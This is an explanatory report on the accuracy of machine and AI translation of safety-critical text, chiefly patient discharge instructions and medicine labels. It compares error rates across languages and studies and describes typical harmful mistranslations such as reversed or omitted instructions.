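# How AI assistants should translate safety-critical labels and instructions

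## Who relies on translated safety information, and why they cannot check it

A parent buys syrup for a child's fever in a country whose language the parent cannot read. The parent photographs the label, and an AI assistant translates it into a few clear lines giving the medicine's name, the dose by weight, and the hours to wait between doses. If the dose is wrong, the translation may give no hint of it, and the parent cannot check the dose against the original label.

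A translation is safety-critical if a reader will act on it and a mistake could injure someone. Examples include hospital discharge instructions, ingredient lists (for a person with an allergy), and hazard warnings on chemicals or machinery. AI assistants will translate any of these in seconds. Most of the research on how well they do it concerns patient instructions translated out of English, usually for American hospitals. Researchers have studied food labels far less.

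### The reader and the writer

*Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025), a review of how non-experts use machine translation, distinguishes people who read for the gist and don't know the source language from people who communicate with others and don't know the target language. The parent with the syrup is in the first group, and a nurse who types discharge instructions in English for a family that reads Somali is in the second.

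The parent can read the translation and may notice a sentence that breaks off or a dose that sounds absurd for a toddler. If the label uses a familiar script, the parent can also match the digits and perhaps the drug name, but cannot tell if a warning has been left out entirely. The nurse can check the English, shorten it and spell out the abbreviations, but cannot read the Somali. A common workaround is back-translation, which means translating the output back into English and comparing the two English versions.

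The family reads the Somali but not the English. Neither the nurse nor the family can compare the two texts, so both can miss a mistake. They can at least talk to each other, through an interpreter if there is one, but the parent with the bottle has no way to ask whoever wrote the label.

The same document can leave different people unable to check the translation, depending on who translates it. Suppose the hospital hands over an English sheet and the family photographs it at home to translate it. The translation is still from English to Somali, but the person relying on the machine is now a reader. The safeguards also change, because American rules that require human review of some machine translations apply to the hospital but not to a translation the family makes on a phone.

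Professional translators close this gap by knowing both languages. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) points out that they also work from a brief that states the translation's purpose and readers, and that they repair faults in the source. A parent who pastes in a label rarely supplies a brief, and may not realise that one would help.

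### How a machine produces a translation

Neural machine translation uses a neural network built only to translate; Google Translate, in the medical studies of 2019 and 2021, was a system of this type. Developers train the network on very large numbers of sentences paired with existing translations. Given a new sentence, the network converts it into numbers and then writes the translation one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, given the source text and the pieces already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

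P(translation | source) = P(y₁ | source) × P(y₂ | source, y₁) × P(y₃ | source, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the successive pieces. The program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches an end marker.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind ChatGPT or Claude, also writes piece by piece, and differs from neural machine translation mainly in its training. It learns from enormous amounts of ordinary text, most of it not paired with any translation, and is then trained further to follow requests, including requests to translate. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) credits LLMs with better use of context across a whole passage, whereas neural machine translation has trouble with specialised terms and longer texts. An LLM can also simplify or summarise as it translates,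 but this flexibility brings a risk of hallucination, which is plausible text with no basis in the source. Seattle Children's Hospital chose neural machine translation over an LLM for its trial partly because of this risk, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025).

Neither design has a built-in step that compares the finished translation with the facts. An assistant can reread its draft, but it normally does so with the same network that made the mistake. Training reliably produces text that resembles good writing in the target language, so a translation can read smoothly even when its meaning is wrong or part of the original is missing. In the Seattle trial, an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube through the nose) before each feed was translated as an instruction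 to check a test tube. In another case, the translation kept the sentence "I do not feel good" but left out the advice that followed it, which was to take rescue medicine.

Readers who judge a translation by style alone can also distrust one that is accurate. Martos and colleagues had professional translators score Spanish translations without knowing their origin. The machine translations scored lower than the human ones for fluency (3.82 against 4.20 out of 5) but almost the same for severity of errors (4.66 against 4.69).

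Carpuat and colleagues cite research in which awkward or unreadable wording lowered users' trust more than wrong meaning did, even though wrong meaning is more misleading for someone about to act. Savoldi and colleagues add that LLMs make this worse by sounding confident even when the content is wrong. In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) notes that a system can produce highly readable discharge instructions that still mishandle the dose.

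### Why the language pair matters

Translation quality depends heavily on the languages involved. One reason is that some languages have little digital text for training. These are called low-resource languages, however many people speak them. Lopez and colleagues give Quechua and Yorùbá as examples, and Yorùbá has tens of millions of speakers.

The Seattle trial shows how the shortage repeats itself inside a single hospital. The team wanted to tune its translation system on the hospital's own approved patient leaflets. It had 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Simplified Chinese. For Somali the vendor had not enabled tuning at all. (More material was no guarantee of improvement, either. In a small test with two sets of instructions per language, only the Vietnamese output got better.)

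The other reason is how much the languages differ. Chinese has plenty of digital text, but the machine's Chinese translations were clearly worse than the professionals'. Martos and colleagues point to the difference in sentence structure between Chinese and English. How widely a language is spoken is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can translate it safely. Somali, which has little digital text and a structure far from that of English, had the worst results of the four languages.

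The direction of translation also matters, though the evidence is thinner. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which AI tools were often accurate enough for short, simple messages translated from English, but made more errors in longer discussions, in non-European languages and when translating back into English. An English-speaking parent with a foreign-language medicine label needs translation into English. The pattern may not hold for current LLMs, which are trained on more English than any other language and might be expected to write it best. Either way, a good result for English to Spanish does not show that Spanish to English is reliable, let alone Thai to English.

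### What people get without machine translation

The usual comparison for a machine translation is a professional one. For many patients the real alternative is a sheet of English.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that only 8% of patients who prefer a language other than English got their discharge instructions in that language. The figure comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), where it describes something narrower than their sentence suggests.

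Austad and colleagues examined 200 discharge records from 2017 to 2022 from the general medicine wards of one New England hospital. Half belonged to patients who preferred English. The other half belonged to 20 patients each who preferred Spanish, Haitian Creole, Cape Verdean Creole and Vietnamese, and 20 who preferred various other languages. Eight of these 100 patients had instructions in their preferred language. Four of them preferred Spanish, two Haitian Creole, one Cape Verdean Creole and one Vietnamese.

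The 8% figure counts every group equally, so it is not the rate for the hospital, let alone the country. If half of the hospital's non-English patients had preferred Spanish and the rest had split evenly among the other groups, the same results would give 12.5%. The groups are also small, and four out of 20 is compatible with a true Spanish rate anywhere from roughly 8% to 40%. These were ward patients, whereas Wu and colleagues were writing about emergency departments. It is safe to say only that written instructions in the patient's language were rare at this hospital in those years.

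Other estimates are higher but still low. Austad and colleagues mention a children's hospital that started an improvement project from a baseline of 18%. *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025) covers 175 discharges observed at two New York emergency departments in 2023 and 2024, including 73 of patients who preferred a language other than English. The abstract gives 55% as the share of these patients whose papers were not in their preferred language, but the results section gives it as the share whose papers were. The discussion mostly fits the results section, but either way about half of these patients went home with papers in the wrong language. Ready-made handouts in Spanish and Chinese may partly explain why the New York rate is higher than the New England one, since Austad and colleagues looked at personalised instructions.

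Time is a large part of the explanation. The discharge conversations in New York typically took under three minutes, whereas Martos and colleagues report that hospitals might get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly wait multiple days. They take this from *Translating Discharge Instructions for Limited English-proficient Families*, a 2019 study that drew on a survey of 31 language-services contacts at children's hospitals, so it is an informed estimate and not a national measurement. The delay is plausible given the workflow that Lopez and colleagues describe, in which a staff member files a request, the hospital assigns a translator, the translator drafts the text, a second translator sometimes reviews it, and the first translator then finishes the formatting.

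Spoken interpreting does not solve this problem. The New York hospitals offered interpreters around the clock, but staff sometimes had to search for the tablet that connected to them, and observers saw nurses going through the written instructions without an interpreter. Some clinicians used Google Translate on their own initiative.

Translation also cannot supply information that is missing from the source. Austad and colleagues had physicians rate the content of the instructions. The advice on when to seek medical help scored 80.5% of a perfect mark for patients who preferred a language other than English, compared with 88.8% for those who preferred English.

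All of these figures concern the writer's side. There is no comparable baseline for the parent with the syrup, because no institution records which labels people failed to understand. The parent's alternatives are to ask a bilingual pharmacist or passer-by, guess, or go without the medicine.

### How many people use AI translation

Carpuat and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that machine translation has more than one billion users, 99.97% of whom are not professional translators. It is much harder to say how many of them use it to translate safety-critical text.

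Clinicians are the best-documented group. For its *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked 1,342 physicians in 2026 how they currently used AI in their practice. Eighteen percent used it for translation services, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, and 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The published figures do not separate written translation from spoken interpreting, or show how often anyone checked the output. Carpuat and colleagues summarise a British survey of 2,520 public-service professionals, which found that 33% had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had any training in it, and many relied on their own devices.

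The evidence about patients is indirect. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including 39% of Hispanic adults and 56% of Asian adults. Translation was not one of the eight. The figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers, so it leaves out the people most likely to need a translation. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found in an early 2026 poll that 13% of US adults had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool for explanation or advice. Some of those uploads were presumably in a language the person read poorly, but KFF does not report how many.

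The potential demand is large, since more than 25 million people in the United States have limited English. Travellers are the least documented group. Neither Carpuat and colleagues nor Savoldi and colleagues give a figure for people translating labels abroad, though both review everyday use.

### Four possible responses

An assistant that receives the parent's request has four broad options. The first is to translate the label plainly and add nothing. The second is to hedge, by translating the label and stating what is uncertain in the translation, for example that an abbreviation beside the dose could stand for either of two units.

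The assistant can ask for a photograph if the parent typed out the label by hand and may have skipped a line or misread a character, or for a new photograph if the first is blurred or cuts off the edge of the text. It can also decline to translate all or part of the text and tell the parent what to do instead, such as showing the bottle to a pharmacist.

In a single answer, the assistant might translate the ingredients without caveats, say it is unsure about the storage instructions, and decline to give the dose because a fold in the label hides the number.

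## Error rates in translated patient instructions, by language

An assistant's choice between translating a dose plainly and holding back should depend first on how often such translations go wrong. Researchers have measured this for patient instructions translated from English into more than two dozen languages. Their results range from no unacceptable translations among 100 Spanish documents to clinically significant errors in nine out of ten Somali passages. Much of that variation comes from the language and the translation system, but some comes from how the researchers counted errors.

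### How raters score a translation

In most of the studies, people score each translation from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, on four scales. Adequacy is how much of the information the translation keeps. Fluency covers grammar and readability. Meaning is whether the intent and connotation carry over, so a translation that turned "you must return" into "you may return" could score well on adequacy and badly on meaning. Severity is how much the errors could harm a patient.

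Severity is the most important scale for safety. In the Seattle trial, Martos and colleagues scored it as harms the patient (1), impairs care (2), delays care (3), unclear effect (4) or no effect (5). They counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically significant, so that category includes errors that would only delay care. An unintelligible word in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist scored 3, while translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scored 4.

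Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used a different classification in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*. They sorted errors into clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant and life-threatening, and combined the last two.

Some studies report only average scores, which can't be turned into error rates. In the Seattle trial, the professional Chinese translations averaged 4.35 out of 5 for severity, where higher is better, but 20% of the passages contained a clinically significant error.

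The choice of rater can also affect the measured error rate. Martos and colleagues used professional translators, who could compare both texts directly. Khoong and colleagues had bilingual translators put the machine's output back into English, and clinicians then judged the English. When the clinicians marked a sentence as inaccurate, a second translator checked that the back-translation hadn't caused the error. Nobody checked the back-translations of sentences marked accurate, so a translator who tidied up a garbled phrase could have hidden an error. If anything, this makes the published rates too low.

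Raters also disagree with one another. Brewster, Tse and colleagues, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025), recruited 42 raters (professional linguists, clinicians and family caregivers). On a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored between 0.50 and 0.61 for five of the six languages and 0.77 for Armenian. A gap of a few points between two studies may therefore be due only to who did the rating.

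Error rates can be measured per sentence, per passage or per document, and the per-document rate is usually the highest. The rate in a headline tends to be whichever one the study used.

### Google Translate, 2019 to 2021

Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 discharge instructions, containing 647 sentences, into Spanish and Chinese. Emergency clinicians had typed the instructions as free text, and the researchers deliberately included many with medication changes. Google Translate translated 92% of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm appeared in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese sentences (8%).

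Those averages include greetings and explanations of the diagnosis, where a mistake often does little damage. For sentences about medication, the error rates were 6% in Spanish and 16% in Chinese. The counts are small (5 and 13 out of 82 sentences), but a medicine label is almost entirely sentences like these, so these higher rates are more relevant to the parent with the syrup.

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested whether ordinary readers would understand machine-translated instructions. They ran 20 phrases common in their emergency department through Google Translate in seven languages. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 20 bilingual volunteers, none of them health workers or linguists, read the translations and explained aloud in English what each one meant. The translations kept the original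 meaning in 94% of the Spanish readings, 82% of the Chinese, 78% of the Vietnamese, 68% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian.

The Spanish and Chinese results are very close to those of Khoong and colleagues, which is reassuring because the two teams used different methods. The figures for the other languages are much less precise. The Armenian result, for example, comes from two people reading the same 20 phrases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 71%. The published Tagalog figure, 54 out of 60 (90%), also contains an error. Four volunteers read 20 phrases each, which makes 80, and the study's overall total of 330 out of 400 only adds up if the true figure was 74 out of 80.

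The volunteers had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years and spoke English well. A newly arrived patient would probably have understood less.

### Haitian Creole, 2024

In *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024), Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional translators on 20 standardized children's discharge instructions, translated into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. The ChatGPT version was 4.0, according to Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024). A summary from the American Academy of Pediatrics reports that both tools had low rates of clinically significant errors in Spanish and Portuguese, similar to those of professionals.

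For Haitian Creole, by contrast, the rate of severity scores of 3 or below was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professional translators. These percentages fit 20, 14 and 5 out of 60 ratings, the total if three raters scored each of 20 documents. They can't be shares of the 20 documents themselves, because 8.3% of 20 isn't a whole number.

### Azure AI Translator in Seattle, 2025

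The Seattle trial is the most informative of the studies that report error rates, because it included both machine and professional translations of instructions that families had received, and reported rates for both passages and documents. The machine translations came from Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's neural machine translation service.

Martos and colleagues selected 34 discharge instructions issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243, and 27 consisted entirely of hospital template text. The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Two translators per language first trained together on six sets of instructions, then each scored about half the sections. The same translator scored both the machine and professional versions of each text, without being told which was which. When a translator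 couldn't judge the clinical effect of an error, two paediatricians decided.

In Spanish, 7% of sections had a clinically significant error, whether translated by the machine or by professionals. The machine and professional error rates were 41% and 14% in Vietnamese, 52% and 20% in Chinese, and 92% and 13% in Somali.

One in five sections of professional Chinese translation contained an error that another professional thought could at least delay care. Some of those errors were no doubt real, and some probably reflect strict marking. Either way, the professionals' rates are the baseline for the machine's. Different people scored each language, so the machine's higher error rate in Chinese (52%) than in Vietnamese (41%) is weak evidence that it translates Chinese worse. The Chinese raters were also harder on the professionals. The machine's error rate was 2.7 times the professional rate in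 Chinese and 3.0 times in Vietnamese. In Somali it was about seven times the professional rate, which is too large a gap for any plausible difference in strictness to explain.

Martos and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the blinding, the translators rating the texts may have recognised the machine's output from its style. They almost certainly recognised the Somali output, which averaged only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency. That might have lowered its scores, but its adequacy, which concerns the information rather than the prose, was also poor at 2.6, against 4.5 for the professionals.

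### From passages to whole documents

A family receives a document, not a passage, and one bad passage can be enough to cause harm. If each section has probability p of containing a clinically significant error, it has probability 1 − p of being free of one. If errors strike sections independently, all n sections of a document are free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

P(at least one clinically significant error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

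For the Spanish machine translations in Seattle, p is 10/148, or 6.8%, and the average document has n = 148/34 ≈ 4.35 sections. The formula gives a rate of about 26%, and Martos and colleagues observed 23.5% (8 of 34 documents).

The formula's predictions for the other languages are fairly close but always too high. It predicts 90% for Vietnamese (82% observed), 96% for Chinese (88%) and practically 100% for Somali (97%). It overestimates for two reasons. Errors tend to cluster in documents full of difficult terms, leaving easier documents with none. The documents also vary in length, and using the average length overstates the result because each extra section adds less risk than the one before.

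Clustering also explains why the professionals and the machine had the same section error rate in Spanish but different document error rates. The formula predicts that 26% of documents would contain an error for both, but the professionals' ten faulty sections were in only 4 of their 34 documents (12%), while the machine's ten were spread over eight. The difference wasn't statistically significant (P = .22), but 34 documents are too few to rule out a real one. It's therefore fair to describe the machine as being as good as a professional in Spanish for individual sections, but this is less certain for whole documents.

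The same arithmetic applies to the older figures from Khoong and colleagues, whose instructions averaged 6.5 sentences. A harmful-error rate of 2% per sentence implies that roughly 14% of the Spanish documents contained at least one harmful error, and a rate of 8% implies that about 41% of the Chinese ones did. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, for the reasons just given, but they are still far above the 2% and 8% that people usually quote.

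Labels are less likely than leaflets to contain an error because they are shorter. A medicine label may be no longer than one Seattle section, in which case the error rate per section is a reasonable first guess. At the Spanish rate, a leaflet of ten sections would have about an even chance of containing at least one clinically significant error.

### Large language models

*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on translating emergency discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, Kokorelias and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

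*Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024), which appears to be an early report of the same work, used 50 real instructions. In Chinese, GPT was 94.6% accurate and Google Translate was 89.5% accurate. Google Translate had scored 81% in Chinese in the 2019 study. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the methods are probably similar, and Google Translate seems to have improved in between.

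Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the weaker Russian results to complicated English sentences, not to Russian itself. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the same instructions were translated better into Spanish and Chinese. Something about translating into Russian must also have mattered.

Evidence on a slightly newer model, ChatGPT-4o, conflicts. In December 2024, Brewster and colleagues had it translate 20 free-text instructions from a children's hospital, averaging 75 words, into six languages. They prompted it to imagine being a translator at a children's hospital and kept its first answer. Raters scored it the same as professional translators in Spanish and Bengali, and generally lower in Arabic and Chinese. It did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its overall quality averaged 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for the professionals, and raters preferred its version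 only 5% of the time. These averages don't measure how often clinically significant errors occurred.

The model matched the professional translations in Bengali, which is surprising because researchers usually class Bengali as a low-resource language. But the professional translations averaged only 3.5, a fairly low standard.

A conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), is more favourable to machine translation. Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professionals each translated 53 real instructions, typing errors included, into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Professional interpreters then scored all 477 translations without knowing which method had produced them. In Chinese, both tools were non-inferior to the professionals on all four scales, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a margin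 fixed in advance. In Spanish and Portuguese, they missed that standard only on fluency. The frequency of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between methods, though the abstract doesn't give the frequencies.

This test was easier to pass because the margin was 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 in Seattle, but that alone doesn't explain the different results. In Seattle, the machine's Chinese trailed by 0.91 points on severity (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.12) and would have failed with either margin. The systems, texts, raters and professionals also differed, and we can't tell which of these mattered most. The safest reading is that newer systems translate Chinese better than Azure did in Seattle, but less dependably than they translate Spanish.

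The best result comes from a Boston study, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 randomly chosen free-text instructions into Spanish. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters rated the translations, and a score of 3 or lower on any scale counted as substandard. One translation got a 3 from one reviewer because of the word it used for concussion, but the team judged it acceptable after reviewing it.

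Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The researchers had also refined their prompt on earlier batches of the same hospital's instructions, which a parent using a phone would not do. And the reviewers may have been more lenient than the Seattle reviewers, who found clinically significant errors in 12% of professionally translated Spanish documents. Even so, this is good evidence that an LLM with a careful prompt can translate ordinary emergency instructions into Spanish with very few serious errors.

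Wu and colleagues tested less-studied languages on a much smaller scale. In September 2024, they used the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four instructions of 65 to 109 words into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language scored the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian documents and one of the four Portuguese ones. That makes six documents, but the abstract counts only five harmful errors in total. ChatGPT-4 produced none, but it translated only 12 documents, so its true rate could still be above 20%. No tool produced potentially harmful text in Vietnamese, but that result rests on four short texts and one rater, so it doesn't overturn the 41% found in Seattle.

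*Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) covered 26 languages. Bilingual reviewers answered yes-or-no questions about the translated instructions for three invented patients, and 95% of the answers were favourable. Five languages scored below 90%: Amharic, French, Oromo, Portuguese and Yoruba. French and Portuguese are among the best-resourced languages, and other studies found Portuguese translations close to professional quality, so their low scores here suggest that the results depended heavily on the individual reviewers.

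The table lists the error rates from studies with human raters. "Significant" means a clinically significant error by that study's own cut-off. Dates are test dates where known, and otherwise publication dates, marked "pub."

| Language | System and date | Study | Unit counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Google Translate, pub. 2019 | Khoong and colleagues | 647 sentences | 2% significant, 8% inaccurate |
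| Spanish | Google Translate, 2019–20 | Taira and colleagues | 100 phrase readings | 6% lost the meaning |
| Spanish | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 148 sections | 7% significant (professionals 7%) |
| Spanish | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 34 documents | 24% significant (professionals 12%) |
| Spanish | Claude Sonnet 3.5, pub. 2026 | Carreras Tartak and colleagues | 100 documents | 0% substandard after review |
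| Chinese | Google Translate, pub. 2019 | Khoong and colleagues | 647 sentences | 8% significant, 19% inaccurate |
| Chinese | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 148 sections | 52% significant (professionals 20%) |
| Chinese | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 34 documents | 88% significant (professionals 59%) |
| Vietnamese | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 148 sections | 41% significant (professionals 14%) |
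| Vietnamese | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 34 documents | 82% significant (professionals 38%) |
| Somali | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 148 sections | 92% significant (professionals 13%) |
| Somali | Azure AI Translator, pub. 2025 | Martos and colleagues | 34 documents | 97% significant (professionals 32%) |
| Haitian Creole | ChatGPT-4, pub. 2024 | Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues | Ratings of 20 documents | 33% significant (professionals 8%) |
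| Haitian Creole | Google Translate, pub. 2024 | Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues | Ratings of 20 documents | 23% significant (professionals 8%) |
| Russian | ChatGPT-4, pub. 2025 | Kong and colleagues | Sentences | About 11% inaccurate |
| Russian | Google Translate, pub. 2025 | Kong and colleagues | Sentences | About 20% inaccurate |
| Armenian | Google Translate, 2019–20 | Taira and colleagues | 40 phrase readings | 45% lost the meaning |
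| Farsi | Google Translate, 2019–20 | Taira and colleagues | 40 phrase readings | 33% lost the meaning |
| Korean | Google Translate, 2019–20 | Taira and colleagues | 40 phrase readings | 18% lost the meaning |
| Albanian | Google Translate and Copilot, 2024 | Wu and colleagues | 4 documents each | 2 of 4 potentially harmful, for each tool |
| Albanian | ChatGPT-4, 2024 | Wu and colleagues | 4 documents | 0 of 4 potentially harmful |
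| 26 languages | Google Translate, pub. 2025 | Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers | 5% unfavourable |

### Why similarity scores are not harm rates

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in the medical literature: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 documents into eight languages, then translated its own output back into English. No human rated the translations. Instead, a program called LaBSE compared the back-translated English with the original. LaBSE converts each text into a long list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then scores how closely the two lists match, from 0 to 1.

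Average scores ranged from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5. Haitian Creole (0.955) and Tagalog (0.950) scored about the same as Spanish (0.954). Anyaegbuna and colleagues also checked whether a model might recover the original from its own mistranslation by making the same mistake in both directions. The average score barely changed when a different model did the back-translation.

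This is encouraging for Haitian Creole, given the 2024 results. But a LaBSE score can't be converted into a rate of harmful errors, because an error's effect on the score has little to do with its effect on the patient. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may miss an invented dose or a reversed instruction, such as "take" for "do not take".

The problem is easiest to see with BLEU, an older measure that counts how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a reference version. If a 250-word translation is identical to the reference, deleting the word "not" from one sentence lowers its BLEU score from 100 to about 99. Swapping a few harmless synonyms would lower the score far more. LaBSE handles synonyms better, but it also reduces a whole text to one number, and a single wrong word has little effect on it.

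When the models translated professional translations back into English, the results scored 0.92 to 0.94 on LaBSE, below the 0.950 average for the models' own translations. This is probably because good translators rephrase text for the reader, while LaBSE scores are higher when a translation stays close to the original wording. The models are unlikely to have consistently outperformed the professionals by this much.

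Comparing the models' translations with one another can also miss errors. The translations agreed closely (0.946 on average), and Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that a model with systematic errors would have stood out. That is true of a model that made large errors, but four models that misread an ambiguous abbreviation in the same way would still agree, and a model that got a single dose wrong would still produce a translation much like the others.

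The documents were also easy to translate. They were vaccine information sheets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and leaflets from the American Cancer Society, all professionally edited. The models may have seen them in training, perhaps along with their published translations. To test for memorisation, the researchers shuffled the sentences, and scores didn't change significantly in 83% of the combinations of model and language, though Claude Opus 4.5's score in Tagalog fell by 6%. Clinicians' own notes are messier, and in the study by Khoong and colleagues, the odds of an inaccurate translation were 2.6 times as high in both languages when the English contained a spelling or grammar error.

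Similarity scores can also mislead when used to compare languages. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on two invented consultation summaries, using BLEU and two similar measures. On the more technical summary, Google Translate scored 0.73 in Vietnamese and 0.26 in Chinese on a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't mean its Vietnamese translation was nearly three times as good. Anyaegbuna and colleagues also found very low BLEU scores in Chinese, which they attribute to the way the measure handles Chinese characters. The Arabic scores had a different problem. The translation agency had started its reference version from an AI draft, so a system could score well partly because its output resembled that of another system.

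### Instructions outside medicine

There is much less evidence about translations of hazard warnings and workplace procedures. One study comes from dairy farming, where English-speaking managers often write instructions for Spanish-speaking workers. *Evaluation of large language model performance in translating dairy-related content* (Ravelo, Carranza and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o in May 2025 by having it translate four short summaries and four eight-step procedures into Spanish. The procedures included giving antibiotics into the udder and moving cows to the milking parlour. Bilingual people with experience of dairy farms then reviewed the translations.

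Most reviewers agreed that the translations were accurate. In 109 of 124 reviews (88%), the reviewer said they would give the text to an employee. Approval by text ranged from 75%, for a summary about moving cows, to 100%.

In one text, however, the model had written "organize them" where the English said "milk them", confusing two similarly spelled Spanish verbs. Every text got at least 75% approval, so at least three quarters of this one's reviewers were willing to give it to workers, either because they missed the error or thought it wouldn't matter. It probably wouldn't, because a farm worker would see what was meant. The same kind of slip in a procedure for mixing chemicals might be harder to spot. Ravelo and colleagues didn't rate the severity of errors, so their results don't show how often dangerous ones occur.

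### How old the tested systems are

None of these studies covers a model released in 2026. The newest system that people have rated on patient instructions is the version of ChatGPT-4o that Brewster and colleagues used in December 2024. The dairy study used ChatGPT-4o in May 2025. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested models from late 2025, but newer ones have since replaced those too.

The delay affects some languages more than others. In Spanish, the tested systems were already close to professionals, so newer models have little room to improve and the old figures are probably still a fair guide, if slightly pessimistic. For Somali and Armenian, the figures could be badly out of date. Azure's 92% is the error rate of one neural machine translation service and shouldn't be quoted as that of a current assistant, but there is no better number. Anyaegbuna and colleagues didn't include either language,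 and in the most recent human evaluation of an LLM's Somali and Armenian, raters still found them the weakest of the six languages tested.

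## Wording that is mistranslated dangerously

Researchers have documented a handful of types of harmful translation errors, most with a fairly clear cause. Many of the examples come from Google Translate around 2019. Current LLMs would probably avoid some of them, but clinicians and manufacturers still write the same ambiguous English.

### Reversed instructions

An emergency clinician told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could speak to a kidney doctor. Clinicians use "hold" to mean temporarily not taking a medicine, but Google Translate rendered it as "keep taking" in Chinese and "keep" in Spanish. The clinicians who judged the translations for Khoong and colleagues rated both errors life-threatening.

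When a doctor tells a patient to "hold" a medicine until the next appointment, it means to stop taking it until then. In most English text, though, "hold" is closer to "keep" than to "stop", so a system that learned from ordinary text will tend towards the wrong meaning. The words "until the next appointment" don't rule that meaning out, because doctors also tell patients to continue a medicine until then. The mistranslation is a sensible instruction, so the patient has no reason to question it.

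Other everyday words cause similar problems. "Positive" can mislead because a positive test result is often bad news. All three tools that Wu and colleagues tested mistranslated "reassuring" in Albanian instructions about chest pain. In the study by Taira and colleagues, the Farsi translation of "do not blow your nose", an instruction for patients with a broken facial bone, meant "do not explode your nose".

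### Missing text

One instruction in the Seattle trial came from an asthma plan, which sorts symptoms into coloured zones. Its translation left out the advice about rescue medicine and the direction that the child take the usual controller medicines to keep from getting worse. Martos and colleagues list this omission among the errors with the worst severity score.

They also describe a harmless omission. One translation dropped "on-call" from an instruction to phone the on-call orthopaedic resident, but it kept the phone number and the hours, so the family could still make the call. The number of missing words is a poor guide to the harm. ChatGPT-4 left out only "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in Albanian instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, and a patient could easily have thought the result was about their own heart.

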